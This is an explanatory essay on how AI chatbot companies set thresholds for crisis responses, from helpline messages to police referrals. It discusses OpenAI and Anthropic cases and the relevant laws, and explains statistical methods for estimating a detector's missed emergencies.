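An earthquake alert has to go out within seconds, but a conversation about suicide or violence often leaves minutes, hours or days to respond. A chatbot company can use that time to choose among actions, from including a helpline number in a reply to calling the police. Each action needs its own threshold, because an unnecessary police visit can do a great deal of harm and an unnecessary helpline number does almost none.

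### A threshold for each action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of these actions for ChatGPT. The mildest is a message with local crisis resources. ChatGPT can also change its reply, for instance by leaving out operational details about a weapon. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a stronger version of this, in which ChatGPT will answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

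Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. After this review, OpenAI may notify a parent or trusted contact if the user seems to be in danger. It notifies the police if the conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The table shows how much the thresholds for these actions can differ. The number of false alarms accepted for each real case is illustrative, not any company's policy. The first four rows use the earlier base rate of 0.15 percent for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For the police, the emergency is an imminent attack, and the table assumes that one user in 100,000 is planning one.

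| Action | Harm of a false alarm | False alarms accepted per real case | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Slight annoyance | 300 | 0.3% | 2 |
| Changed reply | A less useful answer | 100 | 1% | 7 |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private chat | 30 | 3% | 22 |
| Notice to a parent or contact | Exposure, worry, family conflict | 4 | 20% | 166 |
| Referral to police | A police visit, perhaps detention | 1 | 50% | 100,000 |

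A flag from the detector assumed in the first section multiplies the odds of an emergency by 90, which is enough for the first three actions but not for a notice. Confirmation by the reviewers assumed earlier multiplies the odds by another 17. The combined factor of about 1,530 is enough for a notice but far too small for a referral to the police. Only 1.5 percent of confirmed cases would involve a real plan, so referring them all would produce about 65 mistaken referrals for each correct one. A referral therefore needs evidence that a flag and a quick reading don't provide, such as a pattern across weeks of conversations. OpenAI says it investigates a limited subset of cases in this way, using structured criteria to assess the risk.

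One of the October measures has no risk threshold. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to every user it predicts is under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. One drawback of this policy of acting on everyone is that it will also restrict some adults whom the system misclassifies as teenagers.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out on May 7, 2026, lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if they seem to be at risk of suicide. The announcement and a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

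1. The user names one other adult in the settings and provides an email address and, ideally, a phone number.
2. That person receives an invitation and has one week to accept it. Otherwise the feature stays off.
3. Automated monitoring looks for signs that the user is talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
4. If the monitoring flags a conversation for review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
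5. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message, which gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It doesn't include any of the chat.

The system warns the user that a friend may be notified before any person has read the conversation, so reviewers can stop a false alarm from reaching the friend but not the user. If everyone enrolled, the assumed detector at its middle threshold would mistakenly warn 9,985 people per million. Some might find the warning reassuring, while others might write less openly afterwards.

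The warning resembles a cancel window, except that OpenAI's steps do not invite the user to cancel. That is sensible, because someone planning suicide may cancel to keep others from interfering.

The two descriptions define the emergency slightly differently. In May, OpenAI wrote of people who might have discussed harming themselves, while the help page refers only to suicide. If reviewers apply the narrower definition, fewer cases will count as real, and the detector's positive predictive value will be lower even if its scores don't change.

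Trusted Contact can help only people who have set it up and whose contact has accepted. The assumed detector and reviewers together find 76.5 percent of real cases, but if one in ten people in crisis had an active contact, notices would go out for fewer than 8 percent of those in crisis. OpenAI could probably help more people by persuading users to enrol than by lowering the threshold. An hour may also be too long for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service.

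Its main advantage is consent. Unlike with a police referral, users choose who hears about them and can withdraw at any time, so the person who bears most of the harm from a false alarm has agreed to the risk.

### Parental notices and how they performed in a test

For teenagers, OpenAI notifies a parent instead. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that ChatGPT uses its teen version for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Parents receive notices only if they have linked their own account to their child's, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers without a linked parent account still get the other protections.

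OpenAI's stated policy favours a low threshold. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes the company as accepting that it "might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn’t real danger" because it would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

A 2026 test found the opposite pattern. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's online safety, set up more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts linked to parents' accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the assessment produced two alerts across 450 prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, told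 NPR that his team recommends teenagers don't use the product (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

Two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean a sensitivity of 0.4 percent, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and some may not have justified an alert. Prompts about disordered eating may not have been covered, since in August NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) described alerts about eating disorders as a future addition. The result for the new accounts is more informative. If all 12 accounts deserved an alert and none got one, the true alert rate is unlikely to be above about 22 percent.

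The test does not show which stage failed. The automated threshold may have been too high, the reviewers may have recognised the chats as tests, or the link between the accounts may not have worked. Lowering the threshold would fix only the first problem. OpenAI could find out which stage failed by tracing each test conversation through the system and recording where it stopped.

Explicit statements should also be the easiest to detect. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. A detector that passes a test of direct statements may therefore still miss teenagers who describe their distress indirectly.

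### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user, but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of these decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the killer's name became public.

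The automated detector flagged the first account, so a lower threshold for flagging would have made no difference there. The emergency was missed at the higher threshold, when people decided whether to call the police. The ban may also have made later detection harder, because it ended the conversations OpenAI was watching and the company didn't connect the new account to the old one. A ban that stops someone from using a chatbot to plan violence can also hide the planning from the only organisation that has seen it.

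O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible. They now allow for the possibility that a user is about to carry out an attack without having discussed its target, means and timing. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The change may have come before the shooting, since the letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", though news coverage can give the impression that the shooting prompted it.

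If so, the new criteria were no help, because staff had already decided the case. The letter mentions no search through accounts that OpenAI had banned or dismissed under the old criteria. An owner who changes a rule for serious cases should apply the new rule to recent cases that fell just short of the old one, since those people may still be dangerous.

On paper, the change keeps OpenAI's requirement of an imminent and credible risk but alters how reviewers interpret missing details when they estimate the likelihood of an attack. Suppose 30 percent of people planning an attack mention target, means and timing, compared with 1 percent of other users whom reviewers investigate. If a user leaves out any of these details, reviewers should then multiply their estimated odds of an attack by about 0.7 (70 percent divided by 99 percent). A rule that demands all three treats a missing detail as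 though it almost ruled out an attack.

In practice, reviewers may also have begun to refer cases they consider less likely. OpenAI hasn't published a probability for "credible" or a period for "imminent", so nobody outside the company can tell the two changes apart.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Whether the June decision was unreasonable at the time depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not released that number.

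### What the referral figures show

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times. Based on the 900 million weekly users it reported earlier in the year, that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) does not include the countries involved, the types of threat, the number of arrests or any figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI did not say how many conversations it had reviewed.

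These gaps make it impossible to calculate either error rate. If 20 of 200 referrals concerned real plans, the positive predictive value would be 10 percent, and if 150 did, it would be 75 percent. Calculating sensitivity would also require a count of attacks that users had discussed with ChatGPT but OpenAI had not referred. Without an earlier figure, it isn't clear whether the looser criteria have increased referrals.

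OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators alleged that he had spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to attack the police and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

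This may have saved a life, but an attack that the police prevent and a fantasy that would never have led to violence can leave the same record. An owner who counts every arrest as a correct alarm will overestimate the detector's accuracy. The complaint about the missing replies also matters, because it is hard to tell from half of a conversation whether someone is planning, joking or writing fiction.

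OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, account bans or error rates for its age prediction. The company already publishes exact figures for related work. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, along with 126,597 reports about child exploitation to an American clearing house. OpenAI could publish the number of its police referrals in the same way, but the report would be much more useful if the company also followed up on a sample of them to find out what happened.

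### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a broader rule. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its privacy policy, which has applied since September 10, 2026. The policy lets Anthropic give personal data to the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The wording doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

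It also describes what Anthropic may do, but not when. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the company's policies don't explain who makes the decision, how quickly or against what threshold. A company could refer ten users a year or ten thousand under the same wording.

Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to police records described in The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or with customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police information identifying the user, even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

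The cases vary. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee found a history of violence and considered the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said the company "did what it was supposed to do". In July, a user threatened to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic filed its report the next day, when an analyst told police he did not think the threat was credible because no attack had occurred.

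On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September. If he had meant to act that weekend, the report would have come too late. A referral threshold based on imminent danger is of little use unless flagged conversations are reviewed quickly enough for a report to arrive in time.

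The American Prospect notes that Anthropic also declined to show the police the man's messages, citing an internal policy. Withholding the messages protects some of the user's privacy, but it leaves officers with a name and an accusation, without the evidence they need to tell whether the user was joking.

These nine reports may reflect a lower threshold than Anthropic uses for threats against other people. When a company is the possible victim, reporting protects the company, but a false alarm harms the user. The company can reduce this conflict of interest by having the same reviewers apply the same written criteria to every threat, whoever the target is.

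### Evidence on error rates

No AI company has published both the sensitivity and the positive predictive value of its crisis referrals. The closest evidence comes from suicide prediction and school monitoring, but neither matches the task exactly.

Spittal and colleagues' review of suicide prediction found that algorithms working mostly from health records missed more than half of later cases and had likelihood ratios of at most about 10. At the base rate of 0.15 percent, a ratio of 10 would make 1.5 percent of alarms correct. Under the illustrative tolerances in the table, that justifies changing the reply but not human review. A detector that reads direct statements of intent should do better.

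School monitoring software scans what students write on school accounts and devices and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. One such product, Gaggle, sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 caused by homework.

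That is roughly two false alarms for every alert the officials took seriously. This rate would be tolerable if each alert led to a quiet talk with a counsellor, but not if each one led to a police visit. Raising the threshold is probably the wrong way to reduce the homework alerts, because it would also suppress alerts about students in danger. Better information about what the student was writing, such as the assignment itself, would prevent many of the false alarms about homework.

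In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to the same report. A hospitalisation does not prove that the alert was right, because clinicians can disagree about the same student and frightened officials may act on a weak signal. The figures from both districts leave out students in danger who set off no alert, so they cannot be used to estimate sensitivity.

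### The harm from a false referral and from a miss

A mistaken referral can do serious harm. The Associated Press reported that Tennessee police arrested a 13-year-old girl over a school chat message in which she joked offensively about killing people. Her mother said officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight.

It can be hard to tell whether a referral was mistaken. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony for making a written threat. The sheriff said the woman had described using AI like a "diary".

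If she never meant to hurt anyone, the detector correctly recognised a threat but was wrong about the danger. Its alarm was correct if the owner defines the emergency as "the user wrote a threat", but false if the definition is "the user was going to attack". The criminal charge matches the first definition, but the usual argument for referring people, that it prevents violence, depends on the second.

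Publicity about such arrests can also discourage other users from talking openly. Suppose OpenAI's system and reviewers would find 60 percent of the planned attacks that people discuss with ChatGPT, and a lower threshold would raise this to 72 percent. If more than one in six of those people then stopped discussing their plans, the company would find fewer attacks than before. People thinking about suicide might also stop talking about it if they don't know that the threshold for contacting police applies to planned violence, not suicide.

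The harm from a miss is easier to see. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide. eWeek reports that, according to the lawsuit, he had told ChatGPT that no one else knew about his suicide attempts. If so, no parent, teacher or doctor could have made up for the chatbot's failure to alert anyone.

### The case for lower referral thresholds and the privacy case against them

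Supporters of lower thresholds can start from the expected-cost rule. Suppose a referral would stop one planned attack in ten and an attack would kill eight people. Failing to refer a real case then means 0.8 more deaths on average. If a mistaken referral does a thousandth as much harm as a death, a company should accept up to 800 of them for each real case, which puts the threshold at about 0.12 percent. If it does a fiftieth as much harm, because some referrals end in detention, injury or a lost job, the company should accept up to 40, and the threshold rises to about 2.4 percent.

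Both figures are far below the 50 percent in the table. In that example, the probability of a real plan after a flag and a quick review was 1.5 percent, so the first assumption would justify calling the police but the second would not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm a mistaken referral does and how often a correct one prevents an attack, and there is little evidence on either.

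One argument for a high threshold is that the 800 people referred by mistake gain nothing when others are rescued. This supports a cap on mistaken referrals, but whoever sets the cap should admit that it will leave some attacks undetected.

Supporters also argue that the police can check information a company doesn't have, such as earlier complaints or gun records, before they decide whether to visit. A referral would then be another stage of review, which would justify a lower threshold than an arrest requires. This argument is sound only if the police treat referrals that way. Companies could help by marking each referral as information to check or an emergency, and by giving officers enough of the conversation to judge it.

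Canadian law professor Michael Geist makes the privacy case against low reporting standards in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column about Tumbler Ridge. He argues that they could expose users to "police investigations or worse" and encourage companies to watch people more closely. He also doubts that such a rule would apply only to chatbots. Technology companies carry text messages, emails and documents, so the same duty could presumably apply to almost everything people write.

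The worry about a wider duty is reasonable, but a law could avoid it by naming the services it covers. Chatbots also differ from email because the company's own product replies to the user and may encourage or discourage the plan. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor conversations for violence, so a lower referral threshold would not necessarily mean reading more chats, although it would mean sending more of them to the police.

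Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better than only banning it. He argues that OpenAI should answer for its process and for whether it followed its own rules. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and how many disclosures they make each year, rather than adopt a lower threshold. If the published standards seem too strict, the government can develop uniform ones.

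Publishing the standards would let outsiders notice a bad rule before an attack, with little loss of privacy for users. It might help a few people avoid detection, but a company can explain what kind of risk leads to a referral without listing the words its software looks for. Annual totals, such as OpenAI's figure of 200, are less useful on their own, because a company could report few disclosures if its users are peaceful, its threshold is high or its detector is poor.

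### What the law requires

The first American laws on this subject deal with the mildest interventions. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. Operators must also publish details of the protocol.

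From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots gave users in the previous year and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it sets no minimum sensitivity and no limit on false alarms. The yearly count will have the same weakness as OpenAI's police figure, since a high number could mean many people in crisis or many mistaken referrals.

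Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives operators a reason to avoid misses but almost none to avoid unnecessary helpline messages, so they will tend to set a low threshold. That is probably the right incentive, because an unnecessary message does little harm. Applying the same one-sided penalty to police referrals would be dangerous, because companies could protect themselves by reporting anyone who sounded alarming.

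A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it. Neither law requires a company to notify a relative, call the police or have a person review the conversation.

Canada has considered going further. After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and the federal justice minister said the government would step in if OpenAI did not make changes. NBC Palm Springs reports that victims' families have sued OpenAI, so courts may also influence the threshold. In such a case, the court hears from families affected by a missed emergency, but not from users whom a lower threshold would have reported to the police by mistake.

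## Estimating both error rates from a small review sample

OpenAI's police referrals don't show how many planned attacks the company failed to refer, and every detector has the same problem. Reviewers can find the false alarms by reading a short list of flagged cases, but to find the missed emergencies they would have to search a much longer list of unflagged cases that nobody has read. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes the same difficulty in testing self-driving cars, where engineers have to find a few missed events among a vast number of uneventful ones.

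### What a review of the alarms leaves out

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of the 1,000,000 cases it scores. Reviewers check 300 randomly chosen flags and find 120 real emergencies. If we assume for now that the reviewers are always right, the positive predictive value is about 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 45 percent, and the detector caught about 400 emergencies.

These reviews are also enough to estimate specificity. About 600 of nearly a million non-emergencies were flagged, so specificity is about 99.94 percent whether the detector missed no emergencies or 3,000. But sensitivity is 400 ÷ (400 + missed emergencies), and reviewing only the flags can't show how many emergencies were missed.

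The reviewers then check 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged cases, again at random, and find no emergencies. Pooling all 1,300 reviews would give misleading estimates because reviewers checked 30 percent of the flagged cases but only 0.1 percent of the others. The detector flagged all 120 known emergencies and did not flag 1,000 of the 1,180 known non-emergencies, so the pooled estimates would be 100 percent for sensitivity and only 85 percent for specificity.

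Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an algorithm labels 100 patients as having a disease and 1,000 as not having it. Doctors check 50 from each group and find 49 real cases in the first and 3 in the second. Pooling the reviews gives a sensitivity of 94 percent. But scaled up to the full groups, the 49 cases represent 98 and the 3 represent 60, so the corrected sensitivity is 62 percent.

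The reported interval for the corrected sensitivity, 55 to 68 percent, is much too narrow. The paper's own interval for the share of negative results that are correct allows for between 21 and 162 missed cases, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 38 to 82 percent.

Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. It also shows that a model trained only on the cases an earlier model accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the right answer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links this work to research on verification bias dating back to 1983. Similarly, a type of emergency that a crisis detector never flags may never appear in the reviews as an error.

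### When reviewers find no missed emergencies

If reviewers find no emergencies in n random unflagged cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of emergencies among all unflagged cases is about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. For example, if a share p of the unflagged cases are emergencies, the chance that 1,000 random ones include none is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, or 3 ÷ 1,000.

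In the example, the 0.3 percent limit allows for about 3,000 missed emergencies among the 999,000 unflagged cases. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 12 percent (400 ÷ 3,400) to 100 percent.

Other methods give similar lower limits. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, use a stricter convention that would put the limit at about 10 percent. The Bayesian method that Webber (2012) recommends in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a study of searches through legal documents, would put it at about 14 percent.

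The rule of three gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that using the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect never seen in trials can make it appear more common than it is. Outside knowledge of the base rate can narrow the range. If there were at most 1,500 emergencies per million cases, the detector could have missed at most 1,100, and sensitivity would be at least 27 percent. But owners often estimate the base rate with the same detector, which leaves out the emergencies it can't recognise.

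Reporting only the best estimate gives a system's owners an incentive to review fewer cases. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search can lower their chance of finding a missed document by checking fewer of the documents the search left out. In one of his examples, the true sensitivity is 25 percent, and evaluators check 100 of the 100,000 documents the search left out. About one such sample in 20 would contain no missed documents, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 100 percent.

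Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in a published study of 435 women, which reported that a cervical cancer test had 100 percent sensitivity after correction for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have cut the figure to 70 percent. Bootstrapping, which calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't reveal this uncertainty, because no resample can contain a missed case if the original sample has none.

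### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

Missed emergencies should be more common among cases that scored just below the threshold, so it seems sensible to review more of those. Suppose 9,000 cases are in that band and 990,000 score lower. Reviewers check 500 from each group:

| | Cases | Reviewed | Emergencies found | Cases each review represents | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
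| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 500 | 10 | 18 | 180 | 287 |
| All lower scores | 990,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 | 5,940 |

To estimate the total, the owner weights each emergency found by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the emergencies found

Each case in the upper band had a 1 in 18 chance of selection, so the 10 emergencies represent 180, and the estimated sensitivity is 400 ÷ 580, or 69 percent. For a band of N cases, of which reviewers check n and find a share p to be emergencies, the standard error of the estimated number is:

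standard error = N × √[(1 − n ÷ N) × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)]

The standard error for the upper band is about 55. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate of 180, from 73 to 287, which puts sensitivity between 58 and 85 percent.

That interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. The formula gives the low-scoring group a standard error of zero because reviewers found no emergencies there, but by the rule of three the group could contain up to 5,940 missed emergencies. Sensitivity could therefore be as low as 6 percent, compared with 12 percent from the plain random sample. The bound is worse because the owner moved reviews away from the group with most of the uncertainty. Finding one emergency in that group would have cut the estimated sensitivity from 69 to 16 percent.

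Neyman allocation, the standard formula for dividing reviews between groups, assigns them in proportion to N × √[p × (1 − p)], where N is the number of cases in a group and p is the share that are emergencies. If 1 in 10,000 low-scoring cases were an emergency, the formula would assign 89 percent of the reviews to that group. An equal split would be best only if the 990,000 low-scoring cases included about two emergencies.

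Sampling by score may improve the estimate only slightly. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, it narrowed intervals by about 4 percent when the scores strongly predicted where the misses were. It gave no consistent benefit in their tests on real records of breast cancer recurrence. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on voice-activated devices, groups recordings by whether two detectors agree. With its example figures, the best allocation across these groups reduces the variance of the estimated false alarm rate by about 8 percent.

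*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that using a bad classifier to group cases can make the sampling less efficient but can't bias the result, because people still decide what each sampled case is. This holds only if reviewers choose cases at random within each group. Tang and colleagues also simulated reviews in which real cases had slightly higher odds of selection than others with similar scores, and the estimates of sensitivity became biased. An owner should therefore keep cases that came to light through a complaint or a news report separate from the random sample.

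The weights also matter when an owner uses old reviews to assess a new detector. *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* used a sample selected according to a rule-based algorithm's results. The algorithm's positive predictive value needed no correction, but every measure of the language model's accuracy did, because the sample was not selected using the model's results.

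Reviews of cases just below the threshold are the best evidence on whether to move it, although they do little to narrow the estimate of sensitivity. Ten emergencies in 500 cases is 2 percent, with an interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 percent, so lowering the threshold to include the band would add about 49 false alarms for each extra emergency caught. An owner who accepts 100 false alarms per emergency should lower the threshold, but one who accepts only 16 should leave it where it is. Neither needs to know how many emergencies are among the lowest scores, which matters more for deciding whether to rely on the detector at all.

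### Linking cases to outside records

Death, hospital and police records can reveal emergencies without anyone reading the unflagged cases. Suppose the owner matches all 1,000,000 cases to death records and finds 10 suicides, 3 of which the detector had flagged. The estimated sensitivity for suicide deaths would be 30 percent, with a confidence interval of 11 to 60 percent. Even with so few deaths, this estimate would be more informative than one from 1,000 random reviews.

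The result applies only to emergencies that ended in death, and the detector may be better or worse at recognising the rest. If its alarms saved lives, the death records won't include those successes. The owner also has to know who the users are, which a chatbot company may not, and a user whose death record wasn't matched looks the same as one who came to no harm.

The records must also cover flagged and unflagged people equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, researchers relied on whether signs of a blood clot appeared later, and none did. Checking positive results with a better test than negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A crisis service would make the same mistake if it phoned everyone it had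 flagged but relied on complaints to learn about everyone else.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of emergencies:

estimated total = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

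Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 flags and confirm 400 emergencies. Users' friends and relatives report 150, of which 100 are among the 400. The estimated total is 400 × 150 ÷ 100 = 600, so the detector's estimated sensitivity is 400 ÷ 600, or 67 percent.

Both lists must contain only confirmed cases. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that false entries inflate the estimate. If the owner used all 1,000 flags without reviewing them, the estimated total would be 1,500 instead of 600.

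The two sources must also be independent, so that an emergency found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is hard to achieve. Suppose 600 people describe their plans openly, and another 1,400 only hint at them and appear on neither list. The counts of 400, 150 and 100 could be the same, but the true total would be 2,000 and the sensitivity 20 percent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) gives the same warning about items that are hard for both searchers to find.

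Official records often share this weakness. In Norway, if the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death at work, the doctor who signs the death certificate probably does too, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. That paper also cites earlier work showing that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess how the sources depend on one another, but found only one study that had used three.

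A random sample solves the problem because its cases are chosen independently of what the detector found. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) call this an anchor stream in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. They combined reports of breast cancer recurrence in Atlanta with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients. This method works well when the condition is fairly common. But with 600 emergencies in a million cases, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average, so the owner would again have to use the rule of three.

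### Planting test cases

A detector's owner can also add known emergencies and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 160 of 200, its sensitivity to these test cases is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 85 percent. This takes far less work than searching for real misses.

As with the earlier tests of ChatGPT, explicit test cases can make a detector look too good. Suppose all 200 test cases are explicit, but only 30 percent of real emergencies are. If the detector finds 80 percent of explicit emergencies and 10 percent of the rest, the test will show a sensitivity of about 80 percent, while the true sensitivity is 31 percent.

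Software engineers have a partial solution. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents and asked professionals to find them. The defects were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later. A crisis service could likewise replay real emergencies, with permission and without identifying details. It should include emergencies it learned about from families or hospitals, since a collection drawn only from its own alarms would contain no misses.

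### Combining machine labels with human reviews

A language model can label every case for much less than human reviewers would cost, but its labels contain errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses a small set of human labels to correct the machine's average:

estimate = machine's rate on the unreviewed cases + (human rate − machine's rate on the reviewed cases)

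Suppose the model labels 45 percent of the 700 unreviewed flags as real. Among the 300 reviewed flags, it labels 47 percent as real, while the reviewers label 40 percent as real. The model's rate is 7 points too high on the reviewed cases, so the estimate is 45 − 7 = 38 percent. A later version also adjusts the weight given to the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine labels are biased.

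This saves more work when the machine and human labels agree more closely. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when machine labels are plentiful, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. It also gives a formula for R² based on the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. The table applies this formula to a model with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

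| Cases | Share that are emergencies | Human reviews saved |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 82% |
| Just below the threshold | 2% | 57% |
| All lower scores | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The method saves almost nothing among the 990,000 low-scoring cases, where the owner most needs help, because the model would find 89 of the 99 emergencies but also mislabel about 9,900 other cases as emergencies. If the model's specificity were 99.99 percent, the saving would rise to 43 percent, but the owner would still have to show that the model detects the emergencies the first detector missed. If both systems miss emergencies expressed in the same indirect language, a small human-reviewed sample will probably contain no example of them, and the calculated interval will be too narrow.

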